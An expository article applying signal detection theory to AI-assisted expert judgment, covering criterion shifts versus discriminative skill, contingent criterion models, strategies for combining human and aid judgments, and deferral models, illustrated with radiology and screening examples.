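# Decision thresholds and discriminative skill: how AI assistance changes expert judgment, and what deferral models can correct

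## Two ways an expert's decisions can change

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of yes/no decisions that people make on uncertain evidence, such as deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer or whether a suitcase holds a weapon. The theory describes a decision-maker with two quantities. Discriminative skill is how well the person can tell positive cases from negative ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

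Experts who start working with an artificial intelligence (AI) system that comments on their cases can change in either respect. The difference matters to people who build deferral models, which decide whether a machine or a human expert should handle each case. These models need an estimate of how often the expert will be right, and an estimate made before the expert started using the AI may no longer be accurate.

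Suppose a radiologist calls 80% of cancers positive when she reads mammograms without AI, and 88% some months after her hospital installs a system that marks suspicious areas. These percentages are her hit rate, the share of truly positive cases that she calls positive. A higher hit rate alone doesn't show that the AI made her better, because a radiologist who called every image positive would have a hit rate of 100%. She may now see differences between images that she used to miss. Or she may simply call images positive more readily, in which case she finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for biopsies. To distinguish between these explanations, we also need her false-alarm rate, the share of truly negative cases that she calls positive.

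The same problem arises in research on attention. In vigilance tasks, people watch for rare targets, and their hit rate falls over time. Researchers have often interpreted this fall as a loss of attention, but Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that observers may instead have started to demand more evidence before reporting a target. False alarms can help distinguish the two explanations, because they increase when discrimination worsens and decrease when the criterion becomes stricter. In the classic tasks, however, false alarms are close to zero from the start and have little room to fall, so researchers often cannot tell which explanation is correct.

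### The model and its two numbers

The standard version of the theory, set out step by step in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, assumes that the expert reduces each case to a single number, the strength of the evidence for yes. This number varies even among cases of the same kind, partly because the images differ and partly because the nervous system is noisy. The numbers for many negative cases form a bell curve, and those for many positive cases form another of the same width, further to the right. The expert says yes whenever the number exceeds a threshold, but because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids every error.

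Now put zero at the neutral point, midway between the two curves, and use their common standard deviation as the unit. The distance between the centres of the curves is the discriminative skill, d′ ("d prime"). The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. Negative values of c are liberal (the expert says yes on weak evidence) and positive values are conservative. The hit rate H is the share of the positive curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the negative curve that lies above it:

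H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. Its inverse, z, turns a proportion back into a distance, so z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the skill, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Two observed rates thus yield two numbers. The step depends on the curves having equal width, which real data often violate.

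Suppose the radiologist started with a false-alarm rate of 0.20, so her d′ was 1.68 and her criterion was neutral. Either of two different changes could explain the rise in her hit rate to 0.88. Both are shown here with the number of false alarms she would raise among 900 healthy women.

| | H | F | d′ | c | False alarms per 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 180 |
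| After, criterion moved | 0.88 | 0.31 | 1.68 | −0.33 | 279 |
| After, skill improved | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.35 | 0 | 108 |

If another 100 women in the group have cancer, she finds 88 of them in both histories, eight more than before. She raises 99 more false alarms than before with the liberal criterion and 72 fewer with the improved skill.

The usual way to picture this is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) as the criterion moves and skill stays fixed. The radiologist starts at 0.20 across and 0.80 up, on the curve for d′ = 1.68, at the point where her miss rate equals her false-alarm rate. Shifting her criterion to −0.33 moves her up and to the right along the same curve. Improving her skill moves her to a higher curve, closer to the top left corner, where an expert would catch every positive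 case and raise no false alarms. A higher curve has a larger area under it, and this area equals the probability that the expert would pick out the positive case if shown one positive and one negative side by side. It is 0.883 for the lower curve and 0.952 for the higher one.

Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, describes two equally skilled radiologists, one of whom recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality. She finds more cancers than her colleague but also orders more biopsies that come back negative. Metz adds that the height of the ROC curve depends on the quality of the images and the mix of early and advanced disease as well as on the reader. d′ therefore measures an expert's performance on particular cases with particular equipment, and it can change even when the expert has not.

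### Both kinds of change in practice

In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read examinations without and with help from AI models. With model 1, their average hit rate rose from 0.82 to 0.88 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.11. With model 2, the hit rate rose from 0.83 to 0.85 and the false-alarm rate from 0.14 to 0.17. From these averages, the formulas give a d′ of 2.14 without model 1 and 2.40 with it. With model 2, d′ barely changes (2.03 to 1.99), and c falls from 0.06 to −0.04. These are small changes in a small group, and the rise in the hit rate with model 2 was not statistically significant. Still, the hit rate rose with both models, but the radiologists got better at telling the cases apart only with model 1.

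For model 1, whether the criterion moved depends on where it is measured from. On the scale used above, which starts at the neutral point, c fell from 0.16 to 0.03, a slightly more liberal criterion. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the negative curve, and on that scale it stayed at 1.23 because the false-alarm rate did not change. The two scales differ by d′/2, so when skill changes, the criterion can move on one scale and not on the other. It can also have opposite signs on the two scales. For an observer with 47 hits in 60 positive trials and 21 false alarms in 60 negative ones, Landy gets a criterion of 0.385, which looks conservative, but measured from the neutral point it is −0.20, which is liberal.

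Experience seems to affect mainly skill. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, novices and medical staff judged medical images. When the instructions stressed accuracy, d′ was 1.45 for novices, 2.22 for staff who had completed fewer than four rotations and 2.73 for staff who had completed four or more. The criterion showed no consistent trend (−0.07, −0.41 and −0.16). People can also differ in both skill and criterion. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, six examiners classified tumours of a salivary gland. Two of them discriminated less well and were also more willing to call a tumour malignant. Both differences contributed to their false alarms, so training that addressed only one would not have corrected the other.

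A study of English general practitioners (GPs) shows that a single figure can be a misleading measure of judgment. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, gave 216 GPs 44 written cases of patients who might have lung cancer. National guidelines called for urgent referral in half of the cases. The GPs referred 46.4% of the patients who needed it and 22.8% of those who did not. Their average d′ was a modest 0.77, and it ranged from −0.28 (slightly worse than guessing) to 1.91. Official data record the share of each practice's urgent referrals that turn out to be cancer. GPs from practices with a high share had more conservative criteria but no better d′ than other GPs, so a high share was not a sign of good judgment.

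Kostopoulou and colleagues infer from the theory that instructions and incentives can move a criterion, but only better evidence can improve discrimination. AI advice can do both. A mark on an image is new evidence if the system has detected something the radiologist overlooked, but it can also nudge the radiologist towards answering yes, even when it contains no information. So one cannot tell in advance whether an AI system will change the criterion, discrimination or both, and the nudge may differ from case to case, depending on the AI's output.

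### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has two incompatible meanings in the psychological and medical literature. Psychologists often use it for d′, as Skinner and Giesbrecht do. In medicine it means the hit rate, while "specificity" means the share of truly negative cases that the expert calls negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Kostopoulou and colleagues use "sensitivity" in both senses in the same article, once for a GP's ability to discriminate and once for the share of cancer patients whom a practice referred urgently.

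The statement "AI raised the radiologist's sensitivity" is true in the medical sense for both histories in the table above, but false in the psychological sense for the radiologist who only lowered her criterion. The terms "hit rate" and "discriminative skill" avoid this confusion.

### When a moved criterion is right

The best criterion depends on how common positive cases are and how serious each kind of error is, so a neutral criterion is best only in special circumstances. The choice of criterion therefore matters as well as skill, and one that isn't neutral isn't necessarily a bias that experts ought to get rid of.

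The derivation is short. At a given strength of evidence x, measured from the neutral point, the evidence is exp(d′x) times as likely to come from a positive case as from a negative one. An expert who wants the best results on average should say yes when this ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − π)/π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where π is the prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, and each cost is the loss from being wrong instead of right on a case of that kind. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

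c* = ln(β)/d′

If half of the cases are positive and both errors are equally bad, β is 1 and the neutral criterion is best. If one case in ten is positive, the neutral criterion is best when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is about 16 times as bad at that same prevalence, the best criterion for our radiologist is −0.33, which is where she ended up in the history where only her criterion moved. Whether that shift was a mistake therefore depends on how common cancer is among her cases and how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, neither of which can be determined from her hit and false-alarm rates.

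In screening, the rarity of targets and the harm of missing one push the best criterion in opposite directions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%, which calls for a very conservative criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 in 100,000. At that prevalence, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.68 would do best to call practically every image healthy if misses and false alarms were equally bad. But a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, which calls for a liberal criterion.

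Landy reports that observers usually shift their criterion in the right direction when prevalence or payoffs change, but not far enough. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. In some circumstances, such misses come from a habit of answering "no" too quickly rather than from a sensible trade-off.

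Because d′ is in the formula's denominator, an expert whose skill improves with AI assistance should usually change her criterion too. With one positive case in ten and equal costs, the best criterion is 1.31 at a d′ of 1.68 and 0.93 at a d′ of 2.35. So when both d′ and the criterion change in a study, the expert may have become better or worse at telling cases apart and adjusted her criterion sensibly in response. The best criterion also changes if a machine takes over many of the easy negative cases, because positives become more common among the cases left for the expert. She should then become more liberal, even though nothing about her or the disease has changed.

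### Deferral models

A deferral model has two parts: a classifier, which predicts the answer from the features of a case, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or hand the case to the expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises the total number of errors. Write x for the features of the case, y for the true answer and m for the expert's answer. The system should defer when

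P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this case. The right side is the classifier's chance of being right, which is the probability of its most likely answer. The case therefore goes to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to get it right.

The radiologist's two histories lead to different decisions under this rule. Suppose the classifier gives a mammogram a 22% probability of cancer, so it would answer "no" and be right with probability 0.78. Suppose also, for simplicity, that her hit and false-alarm rates are the same on all kinds of images. Her chance of being right on this one is then 0.22H + 0.78(1 − F). Before the AI arrived, this was 0.80, and the system should have deferred to her. If only her criterion moved, it is now 0.73, and the classifier should keep the case. If her skill improved, it is 0.88, and the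 system has more reason to defer than before. On an image with a 78% probability of cancer, the more liberal criterion raises her chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.84. A system that registered only the rise in her hit rate could not make the right deferral decision on both images.

The rule counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but the radiologist may have moved her criterion because they are not. If so, the system will send her fewer of the doubtful negatives even though she was right to move it. Designers can avoid this by weighting the two errors differently in the rule, but then they have to specify the weights.

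What should the designers do once the expert has changed? Mou and colleagues show that if the cases themselves stay the same, only the left side of the rule needs to change. The classifier can stay as it is. They cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, which is a large change for a system that assumes a fixed expert. (Specificity alone, like the hit rate alone, leaves open whether the radiologists became less skilled or more liberal.)

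The left side of the rule can be updated by recalibration or retraining. Recalibration means re-estimating a few numbers that describe the expert, such as d′ and c, while the learned function of the case features stays fixed. A modest set of recent decisions with known outcomes may be enough for that. Retraining means fitting the learned function again on new expert decisions, to relearn which kinds of case the expert does well on, and sometimes refitting the classifier too. It needs far more data, because the new decisions have to cover every kind of case that the function distinguishes.

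The word "calibration" does not reliably show which of these an author means. In *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026), a predictor learns from all the available samples, and a separate "calibrator" then learns to estimate the size of the predictor's error on each case. Refitting the calibrator would count as retraining because the calibrator is a function of the case features.

The simplest hypothesis is that a deferral model needs only recalibration when the expert's criterion shifts, but needs retraining when her skill changes. This is plausible because the criterion is a single number that she applies to every case, so once the model has the new value, it can calculate the new hit and false-alarm rates from the old d′. Skill depends on what the expert can see in a case. An AI system may make her better at detecting one kind of tumour and worse at detecting another, and a single number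 would not capture that change.

But the hypothesis could be wrong about both skill and criterion changes. If her skill improved by the same amount on every kind of case, the change from 1.68 to 2.35 would also be a single number, and recalibration would be enough. If her criterion now depends on the AI's latest output, she no longer has a single criterion to re-estimate.

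## How AI advice moves the criterion from case to case

An expert who sees the AI's output before she decides has a reason to use two criteria instead of one. If a reliable system has flagged a mammogram, the image is more likely than average to show cancer, so she should need less evidence to say yes. If the system has not flagged it, she should need more. Robinson and Sorkin turned this idea into the contingent criterion model in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection* (1985). The model applies to any pairing of a machine that gives a yes/no signal and a person who makes the final decision. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) describes such pairings in control rooms, flight decks and automated factories, where people work alongside an automatic alarm.

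### The model step by step

The aid first either flags the case or does not. The expert then examines the case herself, with the same d′ as when she works alone. She compares her evidence with a liberal criterion, c₊, if the aid flagged the case and with a conservative one, c₋, if it did not.

The best values come from the formula for the best single criterion, c* = ln(β)/d′. The only change is that the prevalence among all cases gives way to the probability that this case is positive given what the aid has just indicated (the "cue"). If both kinds of error are equally bad,

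c* = ln[(1 − p(signal | cue)) / p(signal | cue)] / d′

where "signal" means a truly positive case. The supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* goes on to derive the hit and false-alarm rates of the expert and the aid as a team. Each is a mixture. The positive cases consist of those the aid flagged and those it missed, and the expert judges the two groups by different criteria. The negative cases consist of those the aid wrongly flagged and those it rightly left alone. So

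H(team) = H(aid) × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + [1 − H(aid)] × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

F(team) = F(aid) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) + [1 − F(aid)] × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋)

If a miss is worse than a false alarm, both criteria should become more liberal by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) gives an example in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The person's best criterion is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when the aid gives no alert.

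### A gain in d′ without a gain in skill

The radiologist from the earlier example has a d′ of 1.68 and a neutral criterion when she works alone. Suppose she now uses an aid with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If half of the images show cancer, a flagged image has a 90% chance of showing cancer and an unflagged one has a 10% chance. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, her best criterion is ln(0.1/0.9)/1.68 = −1.31 for a flagged image and +1.31 for an unflagged one.

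The aid flags 900 out of 1,000 cancers. With her criterion at −1.31, she calls 886 of these positive. She finds only 32 of the 100 cancers the aid missed, because she now wants strong evidence before she contradicts it, so she detects 918 in total. The aid also wrongly flags 100 out of 1,000 healthy images, and she calls 68 of these positive. She adds 14 false alarms among the other 900, for a total of 82. The table compares this result with the results of shifting her criteria too little or too much.

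| What she does | Criterion after a flag / without one | Pooled H | Pooled F | Pooled d′ | Conditional d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 / 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Shifts half as far as she should | −0.65 / +0.65 | 0.897 | 0.103 | 2.53 | 1.68 |
| Shifts optimally | −1.31 / +1.31 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 2.78 | 1.68 |
| Shifts twice as far as she should | −2.61 / +2.61 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 1.68 |
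| Copies the aid | no threshold of her own | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.56 | none |

Pooled d′ is calculated across all aided cases, while conditional d′ is calculated separately for flagged and unflagged images. Under the model, conditional d′ stays constant. When she shifts her criterion optimally, her hit and false-alarm rates are 0.98 and 0.68 on flagged images and 0.32 and 0.02 on unflagged ones, and both pairs give a d′ of 1.68.

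A gain in pooled d′ may therefore come entirely from shifts in the criterion. The radiologist sees no more in an image than she did before. The aid provides information about the case that she doesn't have, and this information affects her decision only by moving her threshold. The liberal and conservative shifts cancel out, so the pooled criterion is 0 both with and without the aid. A researcher who had only the totals would wrongly conclude that her skill had improved greatly and her criterion had not changed.

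Pooled d′ is the right measure of how well the radiologist and the aid perform together, but it doesn't measure her own ability to discriminate. The model predicts that her d′ will return to 1.68 when the aid is unavailable. In *Elbow trauma in children*, the radiologists' d′ rose with one of the two AI models, but that figure is also pooled. Contingent criteria could produce a rise of that size without any of the radiologists seeing more in the X-rays.

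### The most an aid can add

Designers would like to know in advance how much an aid could help. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible pooled d′ for many combinations of human and machine skill. For each threshold that the aid might use, they worked out the person's best two criteria, and they then varied the aid's threshold until the pooled d′ was as high as it could go. A simple formula fits their results closely (the correlation is 0.998):

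best aided d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

Here d′ₕ is the person's unaided skill and d′ₐ is the aid's skill. For the radiologist and her aid, whose d′ is 2.56, the formula gives 2.85, slightly more than the 2.78 in the table. The formula is an approximation, and it assumes that the designers have chosen the aid's threshold to suit the pair.

The possible gains are often small. When the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, the best they can reach together is about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 0.5, the person improves from 1 to about 1.08. If the aid's d′ is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to the aid's performance. Meyer and Kuchar add that even these figures are probably too high, because they assume that the person and the aid make their mistakes independently. A shadow that the software misclassifies as a tumour may well look like one to the radiologist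 too.

Real users can also fall short by trusting the aid too little or too much. Which mistake does more harm depends on whether the user or the aid is better at the task. The radiologist in the table is worse than her aid, so overreacting to it does her little harm, since at worst she ends up copying it. She loses more by underreacting. With half-sized shifts, her pooled d′ is 2.53, a big improvement on 1.68 but slightly lower than the aid's d′ alone. When the aid is much weaker than its user, too much trust is the greater risk and can leave the pair worse than the person alone.

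### Other ways of combining two judgments

Shifting a criterion is only one way a person might use advice. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares the contingent criterion model with six other strategies, most of them first proposed for groups of people or for combinations of detectors.

The most efficient is optimal weighting. It requires an aid that displays how strong its evidence is, not just which way it points. The person averages the aid's evidence with her own and gives each a weight in proportion to its d′. If their errors are independent, the result is

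d′ = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ²)

or 3.07 for the radiologist and her aid. This exceeds the 2.78 of the optimal contingent criterion strategy because a yes/no flag throws away the difference between a borderline case and an obvious one. Exact weights hardly matter, though, since equal weights would give 3.00.

The coin-flip model is at the other end. The person forms her own yes/no opinion with her usual criterion. If the aid's answer matches hers, that is the decision. If not, she picks one of the two answers at random. The team's hit rate is then the average of the person's and the aid's, (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, and its false-alarm rate is also the average of theirs, 0.15. The pooled d′ is 2.07, far below the aid's d′ alone.

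Probability matching is a variant in which the person follows the aid, when they disagree, as often as the aid is generally right. If R is the aid's reliability,

H(team) = R × H(aid) + (1 − R) × H(expert)

and the false-alarm rate follows the same pattern. With R at 0.90, the rates are 0.89 and 0.11 and the pooled d′ is 2.45. People often behave like this when they bet on random events. If a light comes up red 90% of the time they bet on red about 90% of the time, although they would win more by betting on red every time.

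### What people did with a 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments to find out which strategy comes closest to what people do. Their participants were adults recruited at Flinders University in Australia, mostly in their early twenties, with no expertise in the task. They judged whether blue or orange was dominant in squares of random dots. This was hard because each pixel in a mainly orange image had only a 52% chance of being orange. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. The instructions stated the 93% figure. The aid's answer appeared before the image, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

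In experiments 1 and 3, but not 2, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number, and participants knew that higher numbers meant a more trustworthy answer. Experiment 3 added a running score, in which participants gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each mistake. The analysis covers 36 people per experiment and treats orange as the positive answer.

| Experiment | H alone | H aided | F alone | F aided | Gain in d′ (95% interval) | Gap between criteria |
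|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: answer and strength | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.48 (0.20 to 0.75) | 1.26 |
| 2: answer only | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.76) | 1.33 |
| 3: answer, strength and points | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.58 (0.33 to 0.83) | 1.27 |

The aid helped in every experiment, but simply copying it would have given a hit rate of about 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.07. The participants seem to have ignored the strength ratings, since they gained no more from the aid in the experiments that displayed them. Even a simple rule such as "follow the aid when its number is high" would have made some use of the ratings. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) presented the aid's evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions and verbal-spatial descriptions. None of these formats led people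 to use the aid efficiently.

The next table shows how far the participants were from each strategy, across all three experiments combined. The middle column gives the d′ each strategy would produce for the radiologist and her aid. The last column gives the strategy's predicted d′ minus the d′ Bartlett and McCarley observed.

| Strategy | d′ for the radiologist and her aid | Predicted minus observed d′ |
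|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.07 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting (equal weights) | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criteria | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| Answer yes if either the person or the aid does | 2.64 | 0.46 |
| Best decides (always follow the better of the two) | 2.56 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.45 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.07 | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it as a rule of thumb to predict how well people will do with an aid, though they do not think it describes what people do. Someone who follows a 93% reliable aid in 93% of disagreements will hardly ever answer "blue" after the aid answers "orange", but the participants gave that answer much more often. After the aid answered "orange", their criterion was 1.38 more conservative than probability matching predicts, and after it answered "blue", their criterion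 was 1.33 more liberal.

The contingent criterion model fits better without the requirement that the shifts be optimal. Bartlett and McCarley estimated average criteria of −0.54 after a yes from the aid and 0.60 after a no, while the optimal values were −1.19 and 1.19. People shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as was optimal, like the radiologist in the second row of the earlier table. Landy describes a similarly sluggish response to prevalence and payoffs in people who work without an aid.

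### Why different criteria don't prove a shifting threshold

Any tendency to agree with the aid produces a gap between the criteria, whatever mental process is behind it. Bartlett and McCarley therefore warn against treating the gap as direct evidence that people move a threshold.

Suppose a radiologist keeps her threshold at zero and settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. On flagged images, she answers yes wherever she would have without the aid and on half of the rest, so her hit rate is 0.90 and her false-alarm rate is 0.60. On unflagged images, she keeps only half of her yes answers, so the rates are 0.40 and 0.10. The standard formula gives criteria of −0.77 for flagged images and +0.77 for unflagged ones, even though her threshold never moved.

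Her conditional d′ would be 1.03 for both flagged and unflagged images, whereas it would stay at 1.68 if she only changed her criterion with the aid's advice. It drops because she discards her own judgment on a random selection of cases, even though she can still tell healthy images from cancers as well as before. But a lower conditional d′ is not conclusive evidence of this kind of deferral. It would also fall if she looked less carefully because the aid was there, or if the same images tended to mislead both her and the aid, since the flagged healthy images would then be the ones that look most like cancer to her.

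Bartlett and McCarley fitted the competing models to the individual answers but could not separate the two main candidates. They used a score that penalises both poor fit and complexity, so lower is better, and a difference of three to seven points counts as considerable evidence. The contingent criterion model scored 2375, and a model in which each person defers to the aid in some fixed share of disagreements scored 2374. "Best decides" scored 2652. They preferred the contingent criterion model as more plausible. The deference model fitted the data only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, with no typical rate, whereas the estimated criteria showed nearly everyone shifting too little.

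The two accounts do make different predictions about strong evidence. A person who shifts a threshold will overrule the aid when the image is clear enough, while a person who defers at random is as likely to do so on a clear image as on a doubtful one. Bartlett and McCarley proposed testing this by varying the strength of the signal. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) later compared the models at two levels of difficulty, in a task where people classified numerical readings. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their criterion on some trials and defer on others. If people behave this way, the criteria calculated from their aided decisions are partly a by-product of deference, and the plain contingent criterion model is an idealisation.

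### Better aids, worse use

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) found that people used more reliable aids less efficiently. They gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved discrimination and the 60% aid did not, but people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid and fell far short of the best possible with the other two.

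The radiologist's figures show how this can happen without any change in her habits. Suppose she always shifts her criterion by 0.6 in the direction the aid indicates, however reliable it is. If the aid is right 60% of the time on positive and negative images alike, the best shift is only 0.24, which would give her a pooled d′ of 1.73. Her shift of 0.6 gives her 1.64, which is slightly worse than working alone but less than 0.1 below the optimum. If the aid is right 96% of the time, the best shift is 1.89, which would give her a d′ of 3.57. Her shift of 0.6 gives her 2.71, which is much better than her result with the weaker aid but 0.86 below the optimum.

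Meyer and Kuchar note that people in earlier experiments gave valid aids too little weight but kept responding to warnings unrelated to the true state of affairs. A habit of adjusting too little to the quality of the aid would also account for both findings, whereas too much or too little trust in machines would explain only one of them.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid, with 127 participants. They were furthest from the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The contingent criterion formula helps explain the effect of difficulty, because d′ is in the denominator. If harder images halved the radiologist's d′, her best criteria with the original aid would double to about ∓2.6. She should rely more on the aid when she can see little for herself, but people apparently don't adjust enough.

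People also use aids inefficiently in tasks other than the coloured-dot task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife with a 93% reliable aid. Their results were closest to the coin-flip model, which is worse than Bartlett and McCarley's participants did with the dots. Changing how common knives were, or when the aid's answer appeared, made little difference. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Their results were also closest to the least efficient strategies, and they did worse than the system alone. The problem may be partly that the advice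 comes from a machine, since McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combine their judgments much more efficiently than a person and an aid do.

These results do not establish how far an expert will shift. The participants in the dot experiments were students with under an hour's practice, no professional responsibility for the outcome and no experience of the aid's typical mistakes. Radiologists also tend to give AI predictions too little weight, but the students' figure of "half the optimal shift" should not be assumed to apply to them.

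### Whether skill stays the same while the aid is on

The experiments give less support to the model's other claim, that advice doesn't change the person's own discrimination. Bartlett and McCarley assumed in all the models they fitted to the individual answers that participants had the same d′ with the aid as without it, so the good fit of the contingent criterion model does not show that skill stayed constant.

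Some older results that Meyer and Kuchar review suggest that discriminative skill does not always stay constant. Papastavrou and Lehto found signs that people were on one ROC curve when an alert was present and on another when it was absent. Meyer and Kuchar mention that people may examine a case more carefully after an alarm, which could explain the difference. In an experiment by Ingleby, people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better source of information. In an experiment by Murrell, people searched 16 lines in four groups for one that was longer than the rest. A cue that a long line was present did not help them, but a cue to the group that contained it did.

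Murrell's result matters for medical AI because many systems mark a place on the image. A mark can raise a radiologist's conditional d′ above her unaided d′ if it directs her to a spot she would have overlooked, but it leaves her conditional d′ unchanged if it only makes her more willing to say yes. To detect such a gain, a study has to record what the AI indicated on each case and report hits and false alarms separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

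## How criterion and skill are estimated, and how the estimates go wrong

To estimate d′ and c, a researcher needs an expert's yes/no answers to a set of positive and negative cases, and the right answer to each. Overall accuracy cannot replace the hit and false-alarm rates. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) report that in a Chinese programme of pre-pregnancy checkups, doctors' ratings of high or low risk predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy. Fewer than 5% of the births were abnormal, so a doctor who rated every pregnancy low-risk would have been right more than 95% of the time without detecting any abnormal ones.

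To measure how an AI system changes an expert's judgment, researchers need her answers both with and without it. The cases should be the same in both conditions or randomly assigned between them. Otherwise, if the cases happened to be easier after the AI was introduced, the expert's skill would seem to have improved. However, people may recognise cases they have seen before. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked participants whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. They reused speeds and distances with and without automated advice, but changed the order, the angle of approach and the call signs.

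The right answer sometimes depends partly on how researchers define it. Kostopoulou and colleagues calculated a one-year risk of lung cancer for 44 patients described in writing, based on age, smoking and symptoms, and counted patients as positive if their risk was above 6.43%. They had raised the threshold from the 3% in the guidelines to allow for a reassuring chest X-ray. A GP's d′ in that study therefore measures how well the GP distinguished patients above the risk threshold from those below it, not how well the GP spotted cancer. The researchers repeated their analyses with three other thresholds in case the choice affected the results.

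A regression can estimate skill, criterion and the AI's effect on both at once:

P(yes) = Φ[(d′ + δA)x − (c + κA)]

Here x is ½ for a positive case and −½ for a negative one, and A is 1 with the AI and 0 without it. δ is the change in skill, and κ is the change in criterion. Without the AI, the equation reduces to the formulas for H and F given earlier. Adding a term for the AI's flag would let the criterion differ between flagged and unflagged cases.

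### Unequal variances

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If the positive curve is wider, moving the criterion changes the calculated d′ even if skill stays the same.

The widths of the negative and positive curves matter because they determine the slope of the ROC curve when z(H) is plotted against z(F). The slope s is the standard deviation of the negative curve divided by that of the positive curve. Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1, so d′, calculated as z(H) − z(F), is the same everywhere on it. With a slope of 0.6, an expert who becomes more liberal gains only 0.6 units of z(H) for each unit of z(F), and d′ falls. Suppose our radiologist has a slope of 0.6 and lets her false-alarm rate rise from 0.20 to 0.31. Her hit rate rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and her d′ drops from 1.68 to 1.54, although she can tell the images apart as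 well as before.

A measure called d_a corrects for this:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

It equals d′ when s is 1. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, compared the two measures in an experiment with 31 professional airport screeners. Each screener judged 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. Half of these items were familiar from the screeners' training and half were new to them. The screeners were told to judge some images as they would at work, and for the others to call a bag harmless only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The second instruction was meant to make them more liberal, meaning that they would reject more bags.

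Ten screeners hardly changed how many bags they rejected, and Sterchi and colleagues left them out, since the question was what happens to d′ when the criterion moves. The other 21 gave these averages, with d_a calculated at a slope of 0.6 taken from earlier research:

| Items | Instruction | H | F | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Normal | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Familiar | Liberal | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
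| New | Normal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New | Liberal | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

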